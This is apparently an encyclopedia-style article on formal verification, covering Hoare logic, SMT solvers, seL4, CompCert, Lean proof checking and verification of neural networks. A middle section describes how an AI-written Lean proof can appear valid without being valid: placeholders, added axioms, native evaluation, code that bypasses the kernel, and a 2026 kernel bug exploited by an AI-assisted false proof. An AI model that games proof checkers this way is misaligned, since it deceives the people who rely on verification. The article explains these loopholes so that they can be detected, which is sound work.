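# Formal verification of software and its extension to systems built on foundation models

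## Specifications, programs and proofs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, circuit or other engineered system satisfies a precise statement of how it should behave. Engineers use it mainly where failures are expensive, such as in processors, compilers, cryptographic libraries and the cores of operating systems. Most other software gets only testing, which costs less but covers only the cases somebody thought to try. Researchers have recently begun to extend formal verification to systems built on foundation models, the large neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. A proof about such a system can concern the network's numerical weights, the code and other outputs it produces, or the conventional software around the network. The prospects differ greatly among these targets, but the proofs all rely on the same logic, which computer scientists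 developed using programs of a few lines.

Every verification has a formal specification, a formal model and a proof. The specification is a statement in a logical language of what the system must do or must never do. The model describes mathematically how the system behaves; for a program, it usually defines what each kind of instruction does to the values of the variables. The proof derives the specification from the model through a chain of logical steps. The resulting theorem is about the model, so it applies to a real machine only as far as the machine behaves like the model.

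A program can satisfy its specification and still be useless if the specification is too weak. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, includes an absolute-value method whose first specification requires only that the result is never negative. A method that returns 0 for every input also satisfies this specification. The specification needs two more clauses to determine the result: it must equal the input when the input is non-negative, and minus the input otherwise.

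### Testing some inputs, proving all of them

A function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years. In *Structured programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra concluded that testing a sample of inputs can reveal bugs but never show that there are none, so an argument for correctness should depend only on the program's text.

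Taken literally, the claim that testing cannot show the absence of bugs is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input of a function with finitely many inputs proves it correct. A function of two true-or-false values, for example, needs only four tests. Interesting programs almost never have so few possible inputs.

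Testing remains useful even when a program has been proved correct. Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist who gave program proof its standard form in 1969, had expected testing to become less effective as programs grew. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) called it his "basic mistake" to have set proof against testing, since each supplies evidence that supports the other. He also noted that no proof can protect against an error in the specification.

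### Hoare triples

*Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the idea of proving properties of programs to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949. Turing proposed that the programmer attach assertions to points in a routine so that a checker could confirm them one at a time, and he applied the method to a program that computes factorials. Robert Floyd fully formalized the method for flowcharts in 1967. Two years later, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* adapted Floyd's method to programs written as text.

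Hoare's notation, in its modern version, is the triple

{P} S {Q}

where S is a piece of program and P and Q are logical statements about its variables. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. The triple has two readings, and the difference matters in practice:

- Partial correctness: every run of S that starts in a state satisfying P, and that terminates, ends in a state satisfying Q.
- Total correctness: every run of S that starts in a state satisfying P does terminate, and ends in a state satisfying Q.

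Hoare's own worked example is partially correct but does not always terminate. His program divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y from x until the remainder is smaller than y. The precondition is "true", so y can be 0, in which case the program subtracts zero for ever. The proof is still valid because partial correctness only requires the result to be right if the program terminates. A program that loops for ever on every input is therefore partially correct with respect to any specification. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving termination; later versions of the logic added one.

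The logic has one rule for each way of building a program. The rule for assignment works backwards: for P to hold after the instruction x := t, the statement that results from writing t in place of x throughout P must hold before it. The rule for sequences chains two triples together when the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second. The rule for loops carries most of the weight:

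If {P and B} S {P}, then {P} while B do S {P and not B}.

If one pass through the loop body S preserves P whenever the loop condition B holds, then any number of passes preserves P, and when the loop stops, P still holds and B is false. Such a P is called an invariant. This rule is mathematical induction on the number of passes through the loop.

### One loop in full

The following program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The lines in braces are its precondition and postcondition.

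```
{ n ≥ 0 }
i := 0;  s := 0;
while i < n do
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i
{ s = n(n+1)/2 }
```

The invariant is "s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≤ n". This means that s is always the sum of the integers from 1 to i, and the counter i never exceeds n.

It holds at the start because i and s are both 0, and 0 = 0 · 1/2. The second half, 0 ≤ n, is the precondition.

Each pass preserves it. Suppose the invariant holds and the loop condition i < n is true. The body raises the counter to i + 1 and then adds that new value to s, so the new total is

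i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2,

which is the invariant's formula with i + 1 in place of i. And since i and n are whole numbers with i < n, the new counter i + 1 is still at most n.

The loop stops when i < n is false, so i ≥ n at exit. The invariant also gives i ≤ n, so i = n. Substituting n for i in s = i(i+1)/2 gives the postcondition.

That establishes partial correctness. For total correctness, the proof also needs a quantity that decreases with every pass and cannot decrease forever. Here that quantity is n − i, which decreases by one with each pass and which the invariant keeps from going below zero. It starts at n, so the loop makes exactly n passes.

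A few lines of algebra thus cover infinitely many runs. They also show why each condition is needed. Without "i ≤ n" in the invariant, the exit condition would give only i ≥ n, and the last step would fail. Without the precondition, the theorem would be false for n = −2, because the loop never runs and s stays at 0, while the formula gives 1.

The proof also assumes that the variables are mathematical integers with no upper limit, which the program text does not state. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, and the sum passes that limit at n = 65,536. Hoare's paper discusses three ways a machine might handle this. It might never complete the operation, return the largest number it has, or wrap round to zero and carry on. On the first kind of machine, the program is still partially correct but no longer totally correct. On the other two, it finishes with a wrong answer. In all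 three cases the proof is valid, but its model of integers does not match the machine's arithmetic.

### Deductive verification with an SMT solver

Most of the argument above was mechanical. Take the preservation step and apply Hoare's assignment rule backwards, beginning with the invariant at the end of the loop body. Writing s + i for s, and then i + 1 for i, turns it into

s + i + 1 = (i+1)(i+2)/2 and i + 1 ≤ n.

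We still have to show that this follows from the invariant and the condition i < n. The formula to be proved now contains only arithmetic, so a computer can do the rest of the proof.

Dafny and similar tools automate this route. As *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) describes it, Dafny translates a program S and its specification into an intermediate language and from that computes a formula called the weakest precondition, written wp(S, Q). This formula is true of exactly those starting states from which S is certain to stop with Q true. Dafny then passes the claim that P implies wp(S, Q) to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. The solver searches for a counterexample by trying to satisfy the claim's negation. For the loop above, it would look for integers i, n and s that satisfy the invariant and i < n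 but violate the formula just derived. None exist, so the solver returns "unsat", which means the claim is proved.

Verus applies the same method to programs written in Rust. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) walks through a function that finds an upper bound for a list of integers by tracking the largest one so far. Verus turns the function's single loop invariant into three solver queries, one each for loop entry, preservation and loop exit. Even for this small function, the preservation query is about 6,000 lines long, because it includes a long preamble of axioms about lists and other standard constructs.

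The programmer has to supply the loop invariant because a verifier cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run. Apart from the invariant and the loop condition, it has almost no information about the state after an arbitrary number of passes. Dafny does try some annotations automatically, such as n − i as the decreasing quantity for a loop that runs while i < n. According to *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024), simple programs in Verus often need no help from the programmer, but loops, collections and "for every" statements usually do. When verification fails, the programmer has to work out whether the code is wrong or whether it is right and the tool could not find the proof.

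"For every" statements are the main source of trouble. A solver cannot try such a statement on infinitely many values, so it applies the statement only when an expression of a certain shape, the trigger, already occurs in the problem. In an example from *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada, 2025), the solver has the fact that every element of a sequence is even but fails to prove that one particular element is even, because the goal does not contain the trigger. Programmers repair these failures with hints, which are extra assertions in the code. Four open Verus projects each needed between 268 and 1,158 hints, even after Bai and colleagues removed the redundant ones. Giving the solver another 49 general facts about collections made 2 to 9 per cent of these hints unnecessary, but about 2 per cent of functions took twice as long to verify, and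 the worst case took nineteen times as long.

Solvers are also unpredictable. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) shuffled the order of the assertions inside queries, which cannot change their meaning, and timed two leading solvers, Z3 and cvc5, on 60,000 of these variants. They counted a query as unstable when its running times varied by at least as much as their average, or when the solver finished only some orderings within the time limit. In random samples at most 9 per cent of queries were unstable, but for Z3 the share reached 29 per cent among the hard queries of one kind. In some cases a query that took nearly sixteen minutes in its original order took almost no time in a better one. As a result, even a change of names can break a proof that previously succeeded.

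Verification also depends on the solver being correct. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, and earlier researchers have found bugs in such solvers. If a bug made the solver wrongly return "unsat", the verifier would treat that answer as a proof. Sundance, the solver that Shah and colleagues built, has 13,612 lines and outputs a proof with every "unsat", so that a separate program can check the answer. However, on 4,086 Verus queries not used in its development, Sundance solved 90.2 per cent within a minute, compared with 97.7 per cent for Z3 with proof output switched on.

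### Model checking

Model checking avoids the need to supply invariants by considering only systems with a finite number of states, where a state is one combination of values for all the variables and the current position in the program. The checker starts from the initial states and follows every possible step, recording each new state until no more appear. If it reaches a state that violates the specification, the path to that state is a counterexample that an engineer can replay. If it finishes without reaching one, the system satisfies the specification, and the set of visited states is an invariant found by exhaustive search. The process can be fully automatic, which makes it attractive for circuits and communication protocols, where errors can depend on rare orderings of events.

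Model checking suffers from state explosion. Every additional bit of memory can double the number of states, and the state counts of components that run side by side multiply, so ten components with ten states each have up to ten billion joint states. The summing loop, with three 32-bit variables, allows 2^96 combinations, or about 8 × 10^28, although any real run visits few of them. Symbolic model checkers reduce the problem by describing large sets of states with a single formula.

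Bounded model checkers consider only runs of limited length. They typically unroll each loop a fixed number of times, build a finite model of the unrolled program, and use SMT queries to prove that the model cannot reach an error state. Unless the checker can also show that no loop runs longer than the bound, it can miss errors in later iterations.

### Abstract interpretation

A third technique gives up precision instead. An abstract interpreter runs the program on descriptions of values, the simplest being intervals, rather than on the values themselves. Suppose n lies between 0 and 100 in the summing loop. The analyser starts with i and s both equal to 0 and passes their intervals through the loop body repeatedly until they stop growing. To avoid hundreds of passes, it replaces any bound that keeps rising with infinity, then uses the loop condition to tighten the ranges where it can. The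 condition i < n brings the upper bound of i back down to 100, but no condition in the program involves s, so its range stays at "0 or more".

The result is correct, in that every value s can take lies inside the interval, but the interval is too loose to be of much use. The analyser cannot rule out that s overflows a 32-bit integer, although the true maximum is 5,050, so it raises a false alarm. Abstract interpretation needs no invariants from the programmer and copes with large programs, but it produces such false alarms, and somebody has to go through the warnings. Hoare, in his 2009 retrospective, judged it much cheaper to rely on proof where possible than to deal one by one with "a flood of false alarms". The usual remedy is a richer description, such as one that relates s to i, but this slows the analysis.

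### Interactive proof

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle put few limits on what a user can state and prove. A person writes the proof with help from the tool's automation, and a small program called the proof checker, or kernel, accepts or rejects each step. In Lean, the user might recursively define the sum of the first n positive integers, state that it equals n(n+1)/2 for every natural number n, and ask for a proof by induction. Lean then generates two goals, one for 0 and one for the step from n to n + 1, and the user closes each with a command that does the algebra. Such commands can be complex and contain bugs without endangering the result, because they only propose a proof, which the kernel checks from scratch.

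The main advantage of proof assistants over a bare SMT solver is that they require trust in less code. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that compares Dafny, Verus and Lean, describes the choice as one between automation and trust, because a Dafny result is only as reliable as a very large solver, whereas a Lean result depends on a small kernel. Proof assistants can also handle mathematics that automatic solvers cannot, since a person can always spell out the next step.

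*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces the history of proof tools from Automath in 1967 to Lean and identifies human effort as the constant bottleneck. The proof of one operating-system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. Language models have started to reduce the effort needed.

### Rice's theorem, soundness and completeness

Each of these techniques requires invariants, a finite state space, tolerance for false alarms or years of work. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 explains why no better tool will eliminate all such requirements. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program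 has it.

The summing loop shows why. If a tool could correctly decide, for any program, whether it returns n(n+1)/2 for every n ≥ 0, it could also decide whether any given program A stops. We would give the tool a new program that runs A, discards the result, and then runs the summing loop. This program returns the right sums if and only if A stops. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether any given program stops, so the tool cannot exist.

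The theorem rules out a single algorithm that settles the question for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one for the summing loop. It also allows tools that rely on supplied invariants, handle only finite-state systems or restricted programming languages, or sometimes answer "don't know". All the techniques above use at least one of these approaches.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question a user puts to it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always answers "don't know" is sound. Rice's theorem implies that no fully automatic verifier for general programs is both sound and complete. Dafny and most abstract interpreters aim for soundness and give up completeness, so a property they report as proved should hold, but one they fail to prove may also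 hold. A model checker that visits every state of a finite system is both sound and complete, given enough time and memory. A bounded model checker is not sound for claims about runs beyond its bound. A bug in the code can make a verifier unsound even if its design is sound.

Logics can also be sound or complete. Hoare's rules are sound, since they derive only true triples from true facts about numbers, but they are incomplete because they cannot prove those facts themselves. Apt and Olderog give the example {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}, which the assignment rule reduces to the claim that 0 ≠ 1. Adding axioms for arithmetic does not make the rules complete, because no workable set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic. In 1978 the computer scientist Stephen Cook showed that if every true statement about the data can be assumed, and the logical language can express the intermediate conditions,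 then Hoare's rules prove every true partial-correctness triple about programs built from assignments, sequences, conditionals and while loops. The hard parts of program proof are finding the invariants and proving the mathematical statements that remain.

### Neural networks and foundation models

All of this assumes a program that somebody wrote line by line for a purpose, whereas a neural network is produced largely by an automatic procedure called training. The network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, composed of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers called weights, adds further constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it. A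 foundation model is a very large neural network, often with many billions of weights, that its developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In a large language model, the input encodes text as a sequence of word fragments, or tokens, and the output is a probability for each possible next token. Software around the network picks one, appends it and runs the network again, and repeating this produces sentences, programs and proofs. A single run of the network is a fixed, finite amount of arithmetic, so Rice's theorem is not the obstacle to verifying it. But nobody chose the individual weights for a reason that could serve as an invariant, and nobody has a formal specification for most of what people want from such a model.

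## What a checked proof guarantees, assumes and costs

When a proof checker accepts a proof, this establishes only that the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in use. In Lean, every statement is a type, roughly as "integer" is a type in a programming language, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The checker works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. It cannot check whether the definitions describe what they are supposed to, and it takes the axioms as given. If two axioms contradict each other, every statement follows from them, and the checker will accept a proof that 0 = 1.

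A theorem about a program supports a conclusion about a running machine only if the specification, the formal models of the programming language and the processor, the compiler, the hardware and the checker are all correct. Together these make up the trusted base. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a model that leaves out an error path in the code, where every proof about the model would still be valid.

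### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this postcondition:

for all positions i < j in the result, result[i] ≤ result[j].

A function that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies the condition, because the empty list has no pair of positions that could violate it. A verifier would accept the function, and the theorem would be true.

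The specification needs a second clause requiring every value to occur in the result exactly as many times as in the input. Requiring only "the same values" would let the function turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. For plain numbers, the two clauses determine the result, but for records they do not. Someone who sorts emails by date and then by sender usually expects each sender's emails to stay in date order, but the clauses allow any order among them. The clauses also don't limit running time, so a function that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one satisfies them, even though a list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings.

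A theorem can also be vacuous because of its assumptions. The Hoare triple {false} S {Q} holds for every program S and every postcondition Q, since no run starts in a state where "false" holds. Real cases are harder to spot because the contradiction is usually spread over several reasonable-looking preconditions. Tolmach and Klaus describe another case, in which an invariant holds only because the system never reaches the state that matters.

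### seL4

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full access to the hardware and shares it out among programs. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant beyond the name.) It consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented what they believed to be the first proof that a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel does what its specification requires.

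The proof connects three descriptions of the system, all inside the proof assistant Isabelle. The abstract specification defines what each system call does. The executable specification, which a tool generated from a prototype in the language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code itself, interpreted through a formal model of C. Klein and colleagues proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that everything the lower one can do, the higher one allows. For this they defined a relation R between the states of the two levels and showed:

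if R(σ, s) holds and the lower level can step from s to s′, then the higher level can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the two levels start in matching states, then by induction they match after every step. Refinement is transitive, so the C code refines the abstract specification, and any Hoare triple proved about the abstract specification holds for the C code too. The proof also implies that seL4 never crashes or follows a null pointer, and that every system call finishes. The model represents user programs as arbitrary changes to any memory they can reach, so these results hold even when those programs are buggy or malicious.

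The paper says the proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware, the management of caches, and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, therefore puts the verified part at 7,500 lines. One assumption concerns a small table where the processor stores recent translations of memory addresses. The operating system has to clear entries from this table when it changes which programs may use which memory. The 2009 model did not describe the table, so a missing instruction to clear it could have let one program read another's memory without contradicting the theorem. The team relied on ordinary testing for such cases.

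Klein and colleagues also concede the cynic's point that a proof of this kind shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, that it uses simpler concepts, and that whole classes of bugs cannot occur in it. This is a good answer but an incomplete one, because somebody still has to read the specification to check it for other bugs.

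Later work removed some of the assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues added proofs about access control and information flow, and a proof that the binary code correctly implements the C code. According to the blog microkerneldude, the binary proof means that the result can no longer be invalidated by a buggy or compromised compiler, or by a disagreement between compiler writers and kernel developers about what C means. The hardware must still be trusted, because a proof about a processor's documented instructions does not cover a processor that departs from its documentation or a memory chip that flips a bit.

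The team spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing seL4. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine on general tools and libraries and 11 on work specific to seL4. It has 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Most of the effort went into more than 150 invariants. Each invariant takes a lot of work because the proof has to show that every operation preserves it, including operations unrelated to the data it describes. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years.

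The money spent on verification also paid for many bug fixes. Student projects and a port to another processor exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification exposed another 144. Earlier, proving the first refinement had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them because of errors in the algorithms or design.

Formal proofs in mathematics used to take about as much work. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years, but in 2026 an AI system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

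### CompCert and the evidence from compiler testing

A program can be correct in C and wrong in machine code if the compiler mistranslates it. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed and verified in Rocq, addresses this. Its main theorem states that if CompCert successfully compiles a program whose behaviour its formal model of C defines, the assembly code behaves only in ways that the model allows for the source. CompCert may still refuse to compile a program. If the program does something C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, the theorem guarantees nothing about the result. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) reports that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, three quarters of them proof.

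CompCert's theorem relies on formal models of C and the assembly language, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of both. Regehr, a compiler researcher, suggests two ways to gain confidence in the models, which are to study them closely or to test the compiler as if it were unverified. He and his colleagues did the second with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. The programs avoid constructs whose meaning C leaves open, so when two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. The team reported 325 bugs and found some in every compiler it tested.

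CompCert also had bugs, but in unusual places. Six made it produce wrong code, and all six were in the front end, the early part of the compiler, which the proof did not yet cover. One made it treat a signed comparison as unsigned, so it evaluated −1 ≤ 1 as false. Other failures came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. In one case, CompCert generated an instruction that moved a pointer by 44,432 bytes, although the 16-bit field for that number stops at 32,768. The model did not include this limit, so the proof could not rule the instruction out. The assembler, which turns assembly code into binary, rejected it.

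Csmith found no bugs in the parts of CompCert that the proof covered, although every other compiler it tested had bugs in those parts. The seL4 project's website quotes the result that about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong code from CompCert's development version of early 2011. This is strong evidence that the proof was effective, but weaker evidence that CompCert has no bugs left, because a generator can only find the kinds of bug that its programs trigger. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) recall that Csmith eventually stopped finding bugs in the mainstream compilers GCC and LLVM too, and that other methods then found many more.

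In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several machines. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give clients wrong answers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications and two were in verification tools. They found no errors in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. More recently, a tester found two bugs in a program with Lean proofs. One was in a part that had no specification, and the other was in the C++ runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

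So developers of verified software still have to test, but they can aim their tests better. The seL4 website lists code that the proof assumes is correct among the things still worth testing.

### Placeholders, axioms and code that skips the checker

A person who spends years on a proof rarely wants to cheat the checker. A language model that its developers trained to get proofs accepted may produce anything that passes, and its proofs are often too long for anyone to read. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. It covers four ways in which a Lean file can appear to prove a theorem without doing so:

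- Placeholders. The keyword `sorry` makes Lean accept a step without proof. Lean's editor flags a theorem that contains the word, but not one that relies on an unfinished theorem elsewhere.
- Added axioms. A user can declare any statement to be an axiom, including the one to be proved.
- Native evaluation. To save time, Lean can compile a calculation, run it, and take the answer as true. This adds the Lean compiler and some hand-written replacement code to the trusted base.
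- Skipping the kernel. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and such a program can store a theorem that the kernel never checked.

An axiom audit detects the first three. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or indirectly, including placeholders and native evaluations, which Lean records as axioms. For an ordinary proof, it should list at most three axioms: that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that related objects can be treated as equal. Any other axiom needs justification. In an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) estimated that every further axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

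The standard axioms give little cause for worry. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent when infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" are added, which are infinite sets too large to build from smaller ones by the usual operations. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthened this result by showing that the two systems prove the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore imply one in a well-studied extension of set theory.

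One remedy for code that skips the kernel is to check the proof again somewhere the code cannot reach. The Lean tool comparator does this. The person who wants the proof first writes a trusted file containing only the theorem's statement and definitions. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and runs one or more kernels on the data outside the sandbox. It also checks that the statement and all its definitions match the trusted file exactly, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It cannot detect a bug that affects all the kernels it runs.

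### The Lean kernel bug

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is a famous open problem about whether a simple rule for changing whole numbers always leads to 1. The file contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the fault to the kernel's handling of certain recursive data types. In some definitions, an argument disappeared before the kernel had checked its type. De Moura, who created Lean, classes this as a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic.

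Only a program that sends a definition straight to the kernel could trigger the bug, because Lean's normal input route checks the relevant argument. Some users suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could write Lean's stored proof files directly, and the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from. Comparator by itself did not stop the exploit either, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

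A second checker, Nanoda, had also accepted the file. Chris Bailey wrote Nanoda independently in Rust, and it did check the argument that Lean's kernel missed. But the week-old version that accepted the proof had an unrelated bug, and the file exploited both bugs. Nanoda's bug was already public and fixed by then. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

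*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) treats the episode as a reason not to store proofs for independent checking at all. Isabelle, which Paulson originally developed, follows a 1970s design in which "theorem" is a protected data type and only the rules of logic can create objects of that type, so the system does not need to keep the proofs, which take up a lot of memory. Paulson also holds that the logics which do store proofs put too much into the kernel, including the mechanism that failed here. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

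De Moura's post-mortem, published two days later, described some cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. These cases show that a second checker makes deliberate cheating much harder, but because somebody went looking for the bugs, they don't show that independent checkers have caught an error in an ordinary proof. The second checker also has to be independent of the first. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design.

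AI systems had become good at finding such bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a different kernel bug, fixed on 22 July, that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. But Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reported in December that he had yet to see an AI agent try to exploit Lean without explicit instructions.

### Verified proof checkers

The obvious next step is to prove the checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Lean would come with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory.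 "False" has no such interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it as long as the set theory is consistent.

This assurance is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, although only a particular kind of bug would do this. The theorem also concerns con-leche's source code, so the Lean compiler and runtime must still be trusted. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, refines the original algorithm. An error in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a proof that both versions accept is fairly safe from compiler errors.

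Although con-leche is verified, it executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of which included Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded on his blog Xena with *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post sets out four questions to ask about any Lean repository, particularly one that an AI system wrote.

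Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. For about 38 of the OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. Reading the Lean statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

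He then asks whether the code compiles. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes his third and fourth questions as "does the code prove the theorem as stated?" and "does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?" An axiom audit and a comparison with a trusted statement together largely answer the third, and independent kernels address the fourth.

Compiling a large proof can take a lot of memory. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling it. He declined to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and says the current method of exporting a proof to outside kernels does not scale to that size.

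## Proving a property of a neural network

After training, a network's weights are fixed and the network is a mathematical function. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes the linear part of a layer as Ax + b, where x is the layer's input, A is its table of weights and b is its list of constants. The layer then applies a non-linear activation function. The one verification researchers study most is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network f is the composition of its layers. This definition is the formal model, and all its numbers come from the file of weights.

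Bollig describes two small networks with the same structure. One has weights of 0, 1 and −1, and a line of algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, which make it hard to tell what the network computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These tests suggest that it also returns the larger input, with an error of about 0.2 at most, but for 10 and 0 it returns 10.853, an error of more than 0.8.

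To state a theorem about a network, one needs the weights, a set X of inputs and a condition ψ on the outputs. The claim is then

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)).

As with programs, the verifier searches for a counterexample, which here is an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. For the second network, X could be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 10. If ψ requires the output to be within 0.2 of the larger input, the pair (10, 0) is a counterexample.

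### Local robustness

Nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the pictures that show a dog. Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore prove more modest properties, most often local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given input. Suppose a classifier computes one score for each class and its answer is the class with the highest score. If its answer for the input x₀ is c, local robustness at distance ε is the statement

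for all x, if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A typical ε is 2/255, or two of the 255 steps between no brightness and full brightness. Even if the numbers could change only by whole steps, each could take up to five values, and the formula would cover up to 5^3072 images, about 10^2147.

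The theorem covers only one photograph and its near-copies, so it implies nothing about the same dog seen from another angle. It also doesn't imply that c is the right answer. A network can confidently label a dog as a cat and still be provably robust, and a person's label for x₀ is needed to detect the mistake.

### A network with two hidden neurons

The main proof methods all fit on a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

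```
x  in [-1, 1]
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(-x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The claim is that y ≤ 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, a form of abstract interpretation. Since x lies in [−1, 1], h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 2]. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the claim. y could reach 2 only if x were both 1 and −1, but interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as independent.

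A better method keeps x in the bounds. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so h1 ≤ (x+1)/2. By symmetry, h2 ≤ (1−x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x+1)/2 + (1−x)/2 = 1,

because the terms in x cancel. This proves the claim.

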